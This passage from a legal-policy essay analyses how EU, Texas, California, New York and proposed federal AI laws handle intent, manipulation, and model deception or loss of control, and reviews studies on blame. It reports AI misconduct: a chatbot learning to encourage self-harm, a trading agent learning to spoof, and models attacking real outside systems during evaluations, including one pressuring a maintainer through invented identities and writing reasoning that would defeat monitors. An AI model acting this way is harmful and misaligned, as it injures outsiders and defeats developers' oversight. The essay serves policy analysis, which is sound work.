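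Texas took nearly the opposite approach in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026. Section 552.052, as the House passed it, bars anyone from developing or deploying an AI system "in a manner that intentionally aims to incite or encourage" a person to harm themselves, harm someone else or commit a crime. The ban applies to the person who develops or deploys the system, so the intention has to be theirs.

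Suppose a company trains a companion chatbot to keep users talking for as long as possible. Despairing users stay longer when the chatbot agrees with them, so it learns to agree, and it ends up encouraging some of them to harm themselves. In the EU, the ban would probably apply if the company could have foreseen this and did too little to prevent it. In Texas, the company could argue that it aimed only to prolong conversations. A court might infer intent if the company kept the chatbot running after learning about the harm, but knowing that a product encourages self-harm is not the same as aiming to encourage it.

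Other provisions are narrower still. Section 552.055 forbids developing or deploying AI with the "sole intent" of impairing constitutional rights. Mondaq's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* points out that the ban therefore does not apply if a company wants that harm but also has another reason for developing or deploying the system. Companies nearly always want to make money too, so the provision would prohibit almost nothing if read literally. The act uses the same phrase for systems that produce child sexual abuse material or unlawful deepfakes, though other criminal laws also cover much of that conduct.

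The act also bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and it provides that a disparate impact is not enough by itself to prove this intent. A hiring tool's low impact ratio, a figure that New York City's law makes employers publish, would therefore not show a breach on its own.

Developers of general-purpose models cannot foresee everything that customers will do with them, and the act's intent requirement spares developers from answering for every misuse. A rule that required only a harmful effect might also discourage lawful speech, because almost any persuasive text could influence somebody badly. These concerns justify protecting developers who took care, but the intent requirement also protects those who never ran a test.

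### Definitions of intention that a machine could meet

Texas's law and the spoofing ban would both cover more cases if a court could find that the AI system itself had the intention. This requires a definition of intention that does not depend on consciousness. Computer scientists have proposed several, based on how an agent would have acted if its choice had not affected some outcome.

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) describes an agent by its beliefs about what causes what and by its utilities, which are numbers that represent how much it values each result. Roughly, an agent intends to affect something by its action if some other action would be at least as good for it were that thing guaranteed to turn out the same way. Of the results it considers possible, it intends the best one. Under this last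 condition, a surgeon whose patient dies in a risky operation intended to affect whether the patient lived, but the result the surgeon intended was survival.

Ward and colleagues found a flaw in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention. They imagine a recommender system that is rewarded when a user keeps watching, and a user who sometimes falls asleep with the app running. The system scores highest when the user falls asleep, so the definition implies that it intends the user to "watch" by falling asleep, even though it cannot influence whether that happens. The definition also implies that the system does not intend the viewing it causes by showing addictive videos.

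The definition that Ward and colleagues propose instead is simple in outline. An agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under another course of action would make the alternative just as good for the agent. Bob intends to collect the insurance, because he would not burn the garage if the money were coming anyway. He does not intend to destroy Alice's car, because he would still light the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed without it. In symbols, the core condition is:

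E[ U under π ] ≤ E[ U under π̂, with Y fixed as π would have made it ]

Here π is the agent's policy and π̂ is another policy it could have followed. U is the agent's total utility, E is the expected value given the agent's beliefs, and Y is a set of outcomes. The condition fixes these outcomes only in the circumstances where the agent means to cause them, so it excludes the sleeping user. Y must also be as small as possible. Otherwise, someone who gives to charity could count as intending to receive its newsletter, just because the newsletter arrives along with the results they wanted.

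In the spoofing example, the system's utility is its profit. Its policy of displaying and cancelling the large bid earns $100, while selling without the bid earns nothing. If the higher price were guaranteed anyway, selling without the bid would also earn $100. Since 100 ≤ 100, the condition holds, and the system intends to raise the price.

The statute, however, concerns an intention to cancel the bid. If the alternative is an honest sale without the large bid, guaranteeing that no one accepts that bid doesn't change what the sale earns, so the condition fails (100 is not ≤ 0). The condition holds if the alternative is to display the bid and leave it there, which would normally lose $800 but would earn $100 if nobody could accept the bid. The system therefore intends the bid to go unfilled, and cancelling is part of its policy from the start. This comes very close to the statutory definition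 of spoofing, but the test shows it only if the expert who runs the test includes the right alternative.

Experts could also disagree about how to describe the outcomes, and each side in a trial would choose the description that suited it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use a version of the trolley problem in which someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a side track, where hitting one man will stop it before it kills five people. If a modeler treats hitting the man and his death as separate events, the person who diverts the trolley intends only to hit him. If the modeler treats them as one event, that person intends his death.

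### From definitions to experiments

Nobody can directly read a trained system's beliefs and utilities, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version of their definition of intention. An experimenter guarantees an outcome and watches whether the system changes its behaviour. They prove that the two versions are equivalent for an agent that always chooses the best policy and changes policy only when it gains by doing so.

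An expert could test the trading system this way in a market simulator. In one experiment, no one would be able to accept the system's large bids. An honest market maker earns money when others trade with it, so it would have no reason to keep bidding, but a spoofing system would continue. A second experiment would guarantee the higher price and charge a small fee for displaying a large bid. A system that bids only to raise the price would then do better to stop.

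A trading system that no longer learns might keep displaying the bids even in the altered market. The CoinRun agent similarly ran past a coin placed directly in front of it. Ward and colleagues conclude that it did not intend to get the coin, which seems right. But the same reasoning could clear a trading system of spoofing just because its behavior was fixed. Retraining the system in the altered market would reveal more, though some of what it revealed would be about the training process.

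Ward and colleagues also tried the behavioural test on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023:

| Situation | GPT-4's first response | Change to the situation | New response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user who may be having a heart attack asks about chewing aspirin | Call for emergency help and do not self-treat | An ambulance is already coming | Chew an aspirin, unless allergic |
| GPT-4 has the goal of making a user say "banana" | Hints at a yellow fruit | The user says "banana" | Stops hinting |
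| The same goal | Hints at a yellow fruit | The user says "apple" | Keeps hinting |
| A user asks for a translation of French instructions for making the explosive C-4 | Translates them | The user adds that they already know how to make C-4 | Refuses |

The first three results fit the definition well. GPT-4 apparently intended the person with chest pain to get help, and intended the other user to say "banana" but not "apple". In a further test, it learned that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It then steered the user towards saying "monkey" and, once that had worked, "banana". This matters for law because people usually intend the steps in their plans as well as the final result.

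The C-4 result shows how the test can go wrong. Taken literally, it implies that GPT-4 translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues think GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named C-4. Alternatively, it may have recognised them all along, and the new wording led it to give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful. In both cases the added sentence did more than guarantee an outcome, so the change in behaviour is poor evidence of intention. The aspirin test could have the same problem, since news of an ambulance also makes the emergency seem more real.

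These demonstrations used a few prompts on a model that is now old, so they do not show how often the test gives wrong answers. Training a model to hold different beliefs, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3, takes more work but is less likely to give the model an accidental hint.

The definition also covers only direct intent. Under this definition, someone who bombs a plane to collect the insurance on it does not intend to kill the passengers, although courts would usually convict them of murder. A company could benefit from the same omission if its chatbot harmed users as a certain side effect of keeping them talking.

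### Objective standards, machine intent and effects

Ayres and Balkin would avoid looking for intentions inside machines. In their summary for an Oxford law blog, they stress that AI programs are not the responsible actors. They would hold the people and companies that design and use these programs to objective standards, such as reasonable care, or presume that they intended the foreseeable consequences of their actions. A company should not owe less care because it replaced an employee with software.

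Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure of blameworthiness shows how such a standard could work. It takes the amount by which a different choice would have reduced the chance of harm, then multiplies it by a factor that falls as the cost of that choice rises. Suppose that testing the trading system before release would have cut the chance of spoofing from 30% to 5%, a difference of 0.25. If the cost of testing reduces the factor to 0.8, the firm's blameworthiness is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would base the probabilities on what the firm should have known, so not having read the research on systems that learn to spoof would be no excuse.

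Objective standards blur the difference between carelessness and fraud. A firm that ordered decoy bids and a firm that skipped a test would have broken the same rule, though the first deserves a much heavier penalty. It would also be hard to justify imprisoning people who intended no wrong. Objective standards therefore work better for fines, compensation and orders to withdraw a system than for serious crimes.

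Other scholars want courts to examine the system's own conduct. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) lists factors for deciding when AI-generated conduct should count as intentional under a particular legal rule, and applies them to wrongful death claims against a chatbot provider. The paper does not propose making AI systems legal persons. As the law firm Jones Walker explains, it separates who has legal status from how the law assigns intent and responsibility. A court could therefore find that a trading system placed bids intending to cancel them, and hold its owner liable.

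This would preserve the distinction between spoofing and ordinary trading, and could help distinguish purposeful from incidental manipulation under the AI Act. If the companion chatbot stopped agreeing with despairing users once long conversations were guaranteed, its agreement was a means of keeping them talking. But courts would have to rely on experiments that only well-funded parties could run, and whose results depend on the experts' models. Finding that the machine had an intention would not by itself show that anyone at the firm was at fault, so the law would still need a separate rule to hold the firm responsible.

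A rule based on effects can be applied without establishing what the programmer or the machine intended. This suits self-harm and serious financial loss, which are bad however they come about. It suits spoofing less well, because honest traders also place large bids, move prices and cancel orders. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation of 2014 prohibits orders that give, or are likely to give, misleading signals about supply, demand or price, even if the trader did not intend to mislead. But it excuses a trader who had legitimate reasons and followed accepted market practice, so purpose still matters as part of a defence. The firm, which has the logs and the software, must then at least explain why its system placed the bids.

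For learned manipulation, the combination of effect and foreseeability in Article 5(1)(a) is better than the Texas rule because it gives a company a reason to find out what its system has learned. A rule against spoofing needs to be closer to a test of the system's intent. American regulators could prohibit firms from running a system whose large bids are profitable only if nobody accepts them, and require firms to test for this in a simulator. Firms that failed to test could be fined, while people like Coscia who planned the deception themselves could still go to prison.

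## Frontier AI laws that describe models as deceiving and evading control

The Texas act depends on what a developer intended, and the EU's ban on manipulation depends mainly on effects. Laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, instead describe misconduct by the model itself. In these laws, a model "evades" control, "uses deceptive techniques" or engages in conduct that would be a crime if a person did it. The developer must assess the risk of such conduct in advance and report some of it afterwards, but the model itself is not liable.

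### Catastrophic risks and critical incidents in California

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) was the first American law of this kind. The governor signed it on September 29, 2025, effective January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million must assess catastrophic risks.

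The statute, which AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) reproduces, defines a catastrophic risk by both the scale of the harm and the model's conduct. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's activities will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do at least one of the following:

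- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without "meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evade "the control of its frontier developer or user"

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists large-scale deaths and damage as an alternative to the model's conduct, which makes the law's definition of catastrophic risk look much broader than it is. Under the law, a model that evades control but could not cause harm on that scale is not a catastrophic risk.

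The word "meaningful" makes the human-absence clause stricter than the one in the CCW group's paragraph 25. If an employee approved all of a model's proposals without reading them, a regulator could still treat the conduct as unsupervised.

Large developers must publish a framework for managing these risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. Every developer of a frontier model must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Three kinds of incident require actual harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.

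The remaining kind occurs when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" that the developer has in place. The deception must happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, but it doesn't have to cause harm.

"To subvert" describes a purpose, much as "in order to" did in the Commission's 2021 proposal on manipulation, but here the purpose is the model's. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the clause as covering a model that deliberately evades safeguards, although "deliberately" is not in the statute. On a thin reading, a model uses deceptive techniques if its outputs mislead the people or programs monitoring it and this helps it get past a control. A thick reading also requires the model to know that the outputs are false and to want to mislead someone.

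### New York, the EU code and a federal bill

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it on March 27, 2026. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the earlier text with definitions almost identical to California's. The amended law contains the same deception clause, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

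The New York and California laws differ mainly in their reporting deadlines. New York gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it determines that one has occurred or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. A developer that knows the facts therefore cannot delay its report by putting off a conclusion. California's deadline runs from "discovering" the incident, which a developer could interpret as the day its investigation ended.

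New York's bill lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one. It preserves a large developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for the harm. A developer might cite its own model's behaviour as the "factor", but the provision gives no reason to accept that argument.

The EU deals with similar conduct in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). According to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, the code is voluntary and helps developers comply with the AI Act's rules on such models. It covers a model's propensities, or what it tends to do, as well as its capabilities. Examples of propensities in *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, include misalignment with human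 intent and "lawlessness". A model has no legal duties to break, so "lawlessness" presumably means conduct that would be unlawful for a person.

*Safety and Security Framework* (2025), an example of a company policy that the research organisation METR based mainly on the EU code, lists deception, resistance to goal modification and power-seeking among the possible sources of a loss of control. Resistance to goal modification comes close to the definition of goal-directedness, since a system that resists keeps heading for the same outcome when somebody tries to change its goal. The framework describes loss of control itself without an agency verb, as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. That wording covers a model that nobody can stop because of a software fault, whereas "evading" suggests that the model did something to get away.

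The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a US Senate bill, uses the researchers' vocabulary most directly. It defines "scheming behavior" as behaviour by an AI system "to deceive human designers or operators", including by hiding its "true capabilities and objectives". Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the bill on the day California's governor signed SB 53, and it was still in committee in June 2026, according to the bill tracker PolicySoup.

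The bill defines a loss-of-control scenario far more broadly. The definition covers a system that behaves contrary to its instructions, operates beyond the scope people intended, or pursues goals "different from those intended". This would include the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin and a chatbot that wrote 200 words when its user had asked for 100. The bill's definition of AI also uses the older phrase "human-defined objectives", which describes AI as serving goals that people set, although the loss-of-control definition covers systems that pursue other goals.

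This breadth would do limited damage, because the definitions guide a testing programme at the Department of Energy and do not trigger incident reports. Developers would have to take part in the programme before deploying an advanced system, and those that refused would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

### What the comparison with a human requires

The California and New York statutes test whether a model's conduct would be criminal "if the conduct had been committed by a human", so neither state has to decide whether a model can commit a crime. But crimes usually depend on a state of mind as well as an act. Murder generally requires an intention to kill or a comparably grave disregard for life, and theft by false pretence requires a lie. If the comparison replaces the model with a person, a regulator has to know what that person believed and wanted.

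Suppose an agent that manages a hospital's electricity cuts power to one ward to meet an energy target, killing 60 patients. A person who did this knowing that the patients were on ventilators might be guilty of murder. Someone who had no way of knowing might be guilty of manslaughter at most, which is not among the crimes the definition lists. The state of mind could therefore determine whether the model's conduct meets this part of the definition.

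A regulator might ignore the mental element and compare only the physical acts. Nearly any death that a model caused could then count as murder, and the legislature's choice of particular crimes would mean little. Alternatively, the regulator might assume that the imagined person has the same beliefs and intentions as the model. A developer could argue that models have neither, so this part of the clause would never apply.

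The better approach is to imagine a person who had the same instructions and information as the model and took the same steps, then ask what intent a jury would infer. Juries cannot observe intentions either, so they usually infer them from what a defendant knew and did. In the hospital example, the regulator would check whether the agent's records showed patients on ventilators in that ward. If they did, the conduct would look much more like murder than if the hospital had marked the ward as empty.

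This approach lets the listed crimes cover some AI conduct without requiring a theory of machine minds. It is imperfect because models do not use information as people do. The warning about the ventilators might be on page 900 of a document that the agent processed but that did not affect its actions. A jury would probably infer that a person who had just read that page knew about the patients, but the same inference about the agent could be wrong.

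Regulators may rarely have to settle such questions under current laws. The comparison with a crime is part of a definition of risk, so a developer mostly applies it before any incident, by testing whether its model might kill, extort or steal without supervision. After an incident with 60 deaths, the developer might also have to report a loss of control, which requires no such comparison. The mental element would matter much more if a legislature copied the phrase into a law on punishment or compensation.

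### Attacks on real systems during tests

Several incidents in 2026 show how these definitions work in practice. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records for similar conduct. On July 30, it disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January.

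All four incidents occurred in exercises that asked a model to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 released harmful software that 15 real systems installed, then got into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. An internal research model broke into an unrelated organisation's system but stopped when it concluded that the system was real. The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

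In July, agents tested by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise in 10 of 122 runs. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of the 10 incidents, and was tested in 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project by using invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. The institute found no resulting harm.

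These attacks were serious enough that both organisations changed how they test models, but the attacks probably do not meet California's definition of a critical safety incident. They probably would not meet New York's definition either if it were already in force.

| Provision | Anthropic's four incidents | UK institute's test |
|---|---|---|
| California: harm from a catastrophic risk | No, far below the threshold | No, the institute found no harm |
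| California: loss of control | No reported death or injury | No reported death or injury |
| California: deception of the developer | Probably not, since Anthropic found no concealment | No, the model deceived outsiders |
| EU code: serious cybersecurity breach | Possibly | Less likely, since the main attack failed |
| Federal bill: loss-of-control scenario | Yes | Yes |
| Federal bill: scheming | Probably not | Probably not, for the same reason as in California |

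The model in the UK test was clearly deceptive, but California's clause protects only the developer's controls and monitoring, so it matters whom the model deceived. It would not have mattered that another organisation ran the test, because a developer must report any critical safety incident pertaining to its frontier models. Limiting the clause to deception of the developer is hard to justify on safety grounds, since a model that lies to a stranger to get harmful code approved may be just as dangerous. The limit makes more sense if the clause is meant to warn the state that a developer can no longer trust its own monitoring.

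Mythos 5's conduct in the Anthropic incident is a closer case. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. Anthropic later ran new monitoring programs on the record of the incident. Monitors that read the model's reasoning would have missed the attack, because the reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. On a thin reading, this resembles a deceptive technique, since false statements would have defeated the monitoring. But those monitors were not running during the incident, and only weak evidence suggests that the model's statements differed from its internal state.

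The models also did not clearly "evade" control. In Anthropic's incidents, they used a connection that was already open. The UK institute had allowed internet access and found no attempt to break out of the isolated environment. The conduct does match the clause on cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. Each run in Anthropic's incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, with no person taking part between the model's steps. These attacks did not reach the scale of a catastrophic risk, but developers should consider them when assessing whether a later model could pose one.

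### If the models had stolen money

California's statute lists cyberattacks separately, so a regulator could classify these attacks without comparing the models' conduct with a human's. The comparison would matter if the models had stolen money some other way while holding similar beliefs about their surroundings.

Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A person in its position would be like a security tester who had gone to the wrong address. An honest belief that the owner has agreed is usually a defence to theft, so a regulator might conclude that a human who did the same thing would not have committed the crime.

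That defence would help Mythos 5 less. Early in the run, it wrote in its reasoning that releasing the software on the real internet would be wrong. It then concluded on poor grounds that the internet was simulated. When Anthropic edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model generally still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A jury might decide that a person who behaved like this had deliberately avoided the truth.

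*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found further evidence by recreating the UK test in simulations. The model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. However, the information in an answer may not have guided the model's actions. Anthropic regretted having made strong claims in July about what its models believed based on what they had written.

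A regulator could therefore reach different conclusions about two models that took similar actions if they responded differently to evidence. This is reasonable for a rule modelled on criminal law but less satisfactory for a rule about catastrophic risk, because people would be harmed just as much if the model was mistaken as if it was deceiving them.

### When an evaluation exempts the developer

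All of these attacks happened during evaluations, but they would fall outside the deception clause even without its evaluation exception. The exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and these tested hacking ability. If Mythos 5 had tricked Anthropic into switching off its monitoring during one of them, Anthropic could not have relied on the exception. The exception also does not apply to the clauses about harm, so a death in a badly isolated test could be reportable.

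UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes an exercise closer to the kind the exception is meant for. The institute built fully simulated scenarios to test whether OpenAI's model would go beyond its task and attack outsiders. The model did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models. If a developer ran a similar test to see whether a model would deceive the developer's own monitoring, it would not have to report a positive result as an incident.

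Developers test for deception by creating situations in which a model has something to gain from it. They might run fewer of these tests if they had to file an incident report whenever a model was deceptive, which is a good reason to exempt the tests. But the exemption means the state may not receive the clearest evidence of a model's tendencies as an incident report. Large developers must still publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new model, which partly makes up for this.

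The exception for evaluations designed to elicit deception sensibly depends on the evaluation's purpose, so a developer is not exempt just because its model wrote that it was in a test. But the developer usually decides what its own evaluation was for, and after an embarrassing result it might describe a general test as one designed to elicit deception. Requiring developers to record the purpose before the test starts would make this much harder.

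### A trigger that developers interpret for themselves

The case for these clauses is that they name behaviour that most definitions of AI miss. "Infers" covers a spam filter and "selects" covers a naval gun from 1980, but a system that subverts a control has to find a way past an obstacle meant to stop it. This is close to the test that separates a dog heading for its dinner from a rolling stone. In the UK institute's similar account of its incident, the agent kept looking for a way to complete a hard task and deceived people as a by-product, though nobody had told it to.

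The opposing argument is that researchers still disagree about when a model deceives, and these laws leave developers to make the first judgment. Anthropic's account of its incidents changed within weeks. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. In September, after further experiments, it attributed them to recklessness and biased reasoning. Both accounts may have been honest, but a reporting duty that depended on this distinction might have applied in September and not in July.

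Outsiders would have trouble correcting a developer's interpretation. California exempts incident reports from its public records law. The state will start publishing information about them in 2027, but only in anonymised, aggregated form. A developer also cannot report an incident until it discovers it, and Anthropic did not find the January attack until August. Its first search, of about 141,000 runs, missed the relevant records.

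The objection is strong enough that these verbs should not be the only trigger for reporting incidents that involve no death or catastrophe. Legislators could keep the deception clause and also require a report whenever a frontier model attacks an outsider's system without permission, even if the attack fails. That would cover Anthropic's incidents and the UK test without requiring anyone to decide what the models believed. It would also produce far fewer reports than the federal bill's phrase about operating beyond the intended scope. Anthropic's first scan of roughly 481 million records flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, but closer review found the four known incidents and no others of similar severity.

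New York's regulator can recommend amendments, including such a change, in its annual reports, which begin in 2028. California's annual review of definitions covers only which models and developers count as "frontier", so it need not address what "deceptive techniques" or "evading" means.

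## Whether agency verbs shift blame from people to machines

California and New York laws describe models as deceiving developers and evading control, but impose the resulting duties on the developers. Critics of agency verbs still expect people who read that a machine acted to blame the machine more and its makers less.

### The android fallacy and the liability shield

The best-known warning comes from *How Should the Law Think About Robots?* (2016), by Richards, a law professor, and Smart, a roboticist. They use "android fallacy" to mean the idea that robots are "just like people" and that humanoid robots differ in some meaningful way from others. Roboticists call cameras "eyes" and describe a robot as "scared" of an obstacle. In passages quoted on Slashdot, Richards and Smart call this habit dangerous when people write legislation, because robots are tools and will remain so for many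 years. They add that as autonomy increases, it becomes harder to see how a user's commands connect to a robot's behaviour.

Joanna Bryson and two colleagues made a related argument in 2017 against making AI systems legal persons, an idea then under discussion in the European Union. They warned that this could shield humans from liability, according to *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima, Cha and colleagues, 2020). If a delivery robot could be sued in its own name, for example, its maker might escape the claim and the victim might win a judgment against a machine that owns nothing. None of the definitions discussed so far makes a machine a legal person, so the argument applies to agency verbs only if they lead courts or juries to treat a machine as one.

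Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) objects to the phrase "AI makes a decision" in statutes because it blurs the difference between producing an output and choosing to use it. Brookings would have statutes say that systems "classify", "score" or "rank", and reserve "decide" for a "human or institutional act" with legal or material effects. Including institutional acts matters when a lender applies a score automatically. No employee decides about a particular applicant, but the lender has decided to let the score determine the outcome. If "decide" covered only human acts, the lender could argue that nobody had made a decision.

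### When the nearest person takes the blame

Treating every machine as a tool can produce the opposite mistake. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, examined well-known accidents involving automated systems and found that people may assign responsibility to someone who had little control over what the system did. A car's crumple zone absorbs an impact to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", as EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, summarises the idea. Airline pilots are an example. Software controls a modern aircraft for most of a flight, but American regulations make the pilots legally responsible for it, according to Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016)

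Some experimental evidence supports this. *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* (2024) reports that people hold a human more responsible for an AI's mistake if the human could in theory have taken control, even when there was no time to do so.

The officer who approves 60 software-generated targets a day could easily end up in a "moral crumple zone", blamed for the failures of a system they had little control over. Writing "the software selected the targets" helps the officer because it shows that they did not do most of the work. "The officer used software to select targets" avoids the agency verb but attributes the whole act to the person with the least time to think. The CCW drafts' bar on transferring responsibility to machines has a similar weakness, because an army could still transfer it to its most junior operator. Brookings recommends that statutes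 explicitly name developers, deployers and operators, but this will help only if they name whoever had real control.

### Companies also "decide" and "intend"

Lawyers have long used agency verbs for things without minds. A company "decides" to close a factory, "knows" about a defect and "intends" to deceive its customers, and no one concludes that it has experiences. Defenders of agency verbs can argue that courts can treat software the same way.

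When a court finds that a company intended a fraud, it relies on attribution rules, which treat certain acts and thoughts of directors and employees as the company's own. The company can then pay from its own assets. A definition under which a drone "selects" a target usually comes with no such rule, and the drone has no assets. Companies can also be used to shield others from liability, for instance when a parent company puts a risky business into a subsidiary with few assets. The comparison with companies therefore shows only that agency verbs can be safe when the law also specifies who answers for the act.

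A stronger defence is that describing a system in terms of its goals may be the most accurate description available. Drawing on Dennett's intentional stance, Samir Chopra and Laurence White argue in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011) that the law can ascribe knowledge and intentions to a program when this is the best way to explain and predict its behaviour. They would then attribute the program's knowledge to the company that operates it, much as the law attributes an employee's knowledge to the employer.

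The Claude models that attacked real companies during Anthropic's tests show why describing a system by its goal is attractive. A regulator would learn more from "The model was trying to retrieve the hidden data and kept going" than from a list of every command. Calling the model a tool is less informative, although it gives the right answer about who should pay. A law can describe the model by its goal and still hold the developer liable, provided readers don't take the description as an excuse.

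### Experiments that changed the wording

Research on ordinary accidents suggests that grammar can affect blame. In one experiment, readers blamed a woman more, and held her liable for more money, when they read "she toppled the candle" than when they read "the candle toppled". Petersen and Almor (2025) cite this result and a later replication in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, and ran a similar test with AI.

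In one study, 122 students at the University of South Carolina read a story about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose dangerous health advice put many patients in hospital. One version made the AI the grammatical agent and the other made it an instrument. The students rated each party's responsibility from 1 to 100, giving the company 70 on average, the AI 49 and the patients 43. These averages did not clearly differ between the two versions.

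Many ratings clustered at values such as 0, 50 and 100, so Petersen and Almor also used a method suited to such data. With it, they found that students held the company less responsible when the AI was the grammatical agent (p = 0.036). Only students with little experience of AI held the AI more responsible. The effect on the company was stronger among more experienced students, so experience with AI did not prevent the effect. The evidence is weak, because it comes from one story and the p-values are not far below 0.05, but this experiment is the closest of these to the legal question.

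A larger experiment found no such effect. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, had 718 Americans read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems. Half the texts used humanlike wording, such as "how they think and make the decisions they do", and the rest used plain wording, such as "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by how responsible they were for various harms, such as a restaurant chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. With the two technologies combined, the evidence favoured wording having no effect on how participants ranked any of the three.

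To check that reading could change opinions, the team had another 97 people read articles about the dangers of AI. Their view of AI's effect on society became much more negative, but the evidence favoured no change in how they ranked users and developers. The ranking may be hard to shift in one sitting, which makes the main result less reassuring.

The two experiments also tested different things. Petersen and Almor changed the account of the harm itself, as a lawyer might in court. Hou and colleagues changed a general description that people read before judging particular cases, which is closer to how a statutory definition works.

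### Whether the machine's blame is taken from people

Even if a description leads people to blame a machine, they may blame its makers just as much as before, though this seems to depend partly on how researchers ask. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) reports an experiment in which some of the 163 participants read about an AI with a personality. In one story, an AI gave high-status people priority for COVID-19 vaccines, and the humanlike version described it as a tall 30-year-old man who liked hiking and *Star Wars*. Participants who read the humanlike descriptions blamed the AI about 0.7 points more on a seven-point scale, but did not blame the programmers, the company or the government significantly less.

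Joo then had 101 people divide 100% of the responsibility for an AI that showed violent videos to a small child. When the AI was described as "Tony", who could "make intentional decisions", they gave it a larger share and the company a smaller one. Each difference was about a third of a standard deviation and was significant only because Joo used one-tailed tests, which test for a change in only one direction. Because the shares had to add up to 100%, any blame the AI gained had to come from someone else.

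Lima and colleagues found that people mostly blame machines in addition to other parties. They asked 3,315 Americans about harm caused by an AI program, a robot or a human in medicine or war. On a scale from 0 to 3, participants' average wish to punish was 1.42 for machines and 2.41 for humans. They rated the machines' awareness of their actions at 0.54 and doubted that punishing machines would deter them. They also held the manufacturer and others connected with the machine responsible.

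One of their results bears on human-absence clauses. When the story called the machine "completely autonomous" instead of "supervised by a human", participants held its supervisor less responsible and the other people and companies behind it more responsible. Emphasising autonomy may therefore shift some blame from the supervisor to both the machine and its manufacturer.

Other experiments varied what the machine did as well as how the story described it. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told participants in Britain and the United States about an AI that made money for its user by hacking bank accounts. Just over 50 people read each version of the story and rated blame from 0 to 100.

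| Who chose what to do | Blame on the user | Blame on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the hacking | 87 | 47 |
| The user chose the goal, the AI chose the hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both | 49 | 73 |

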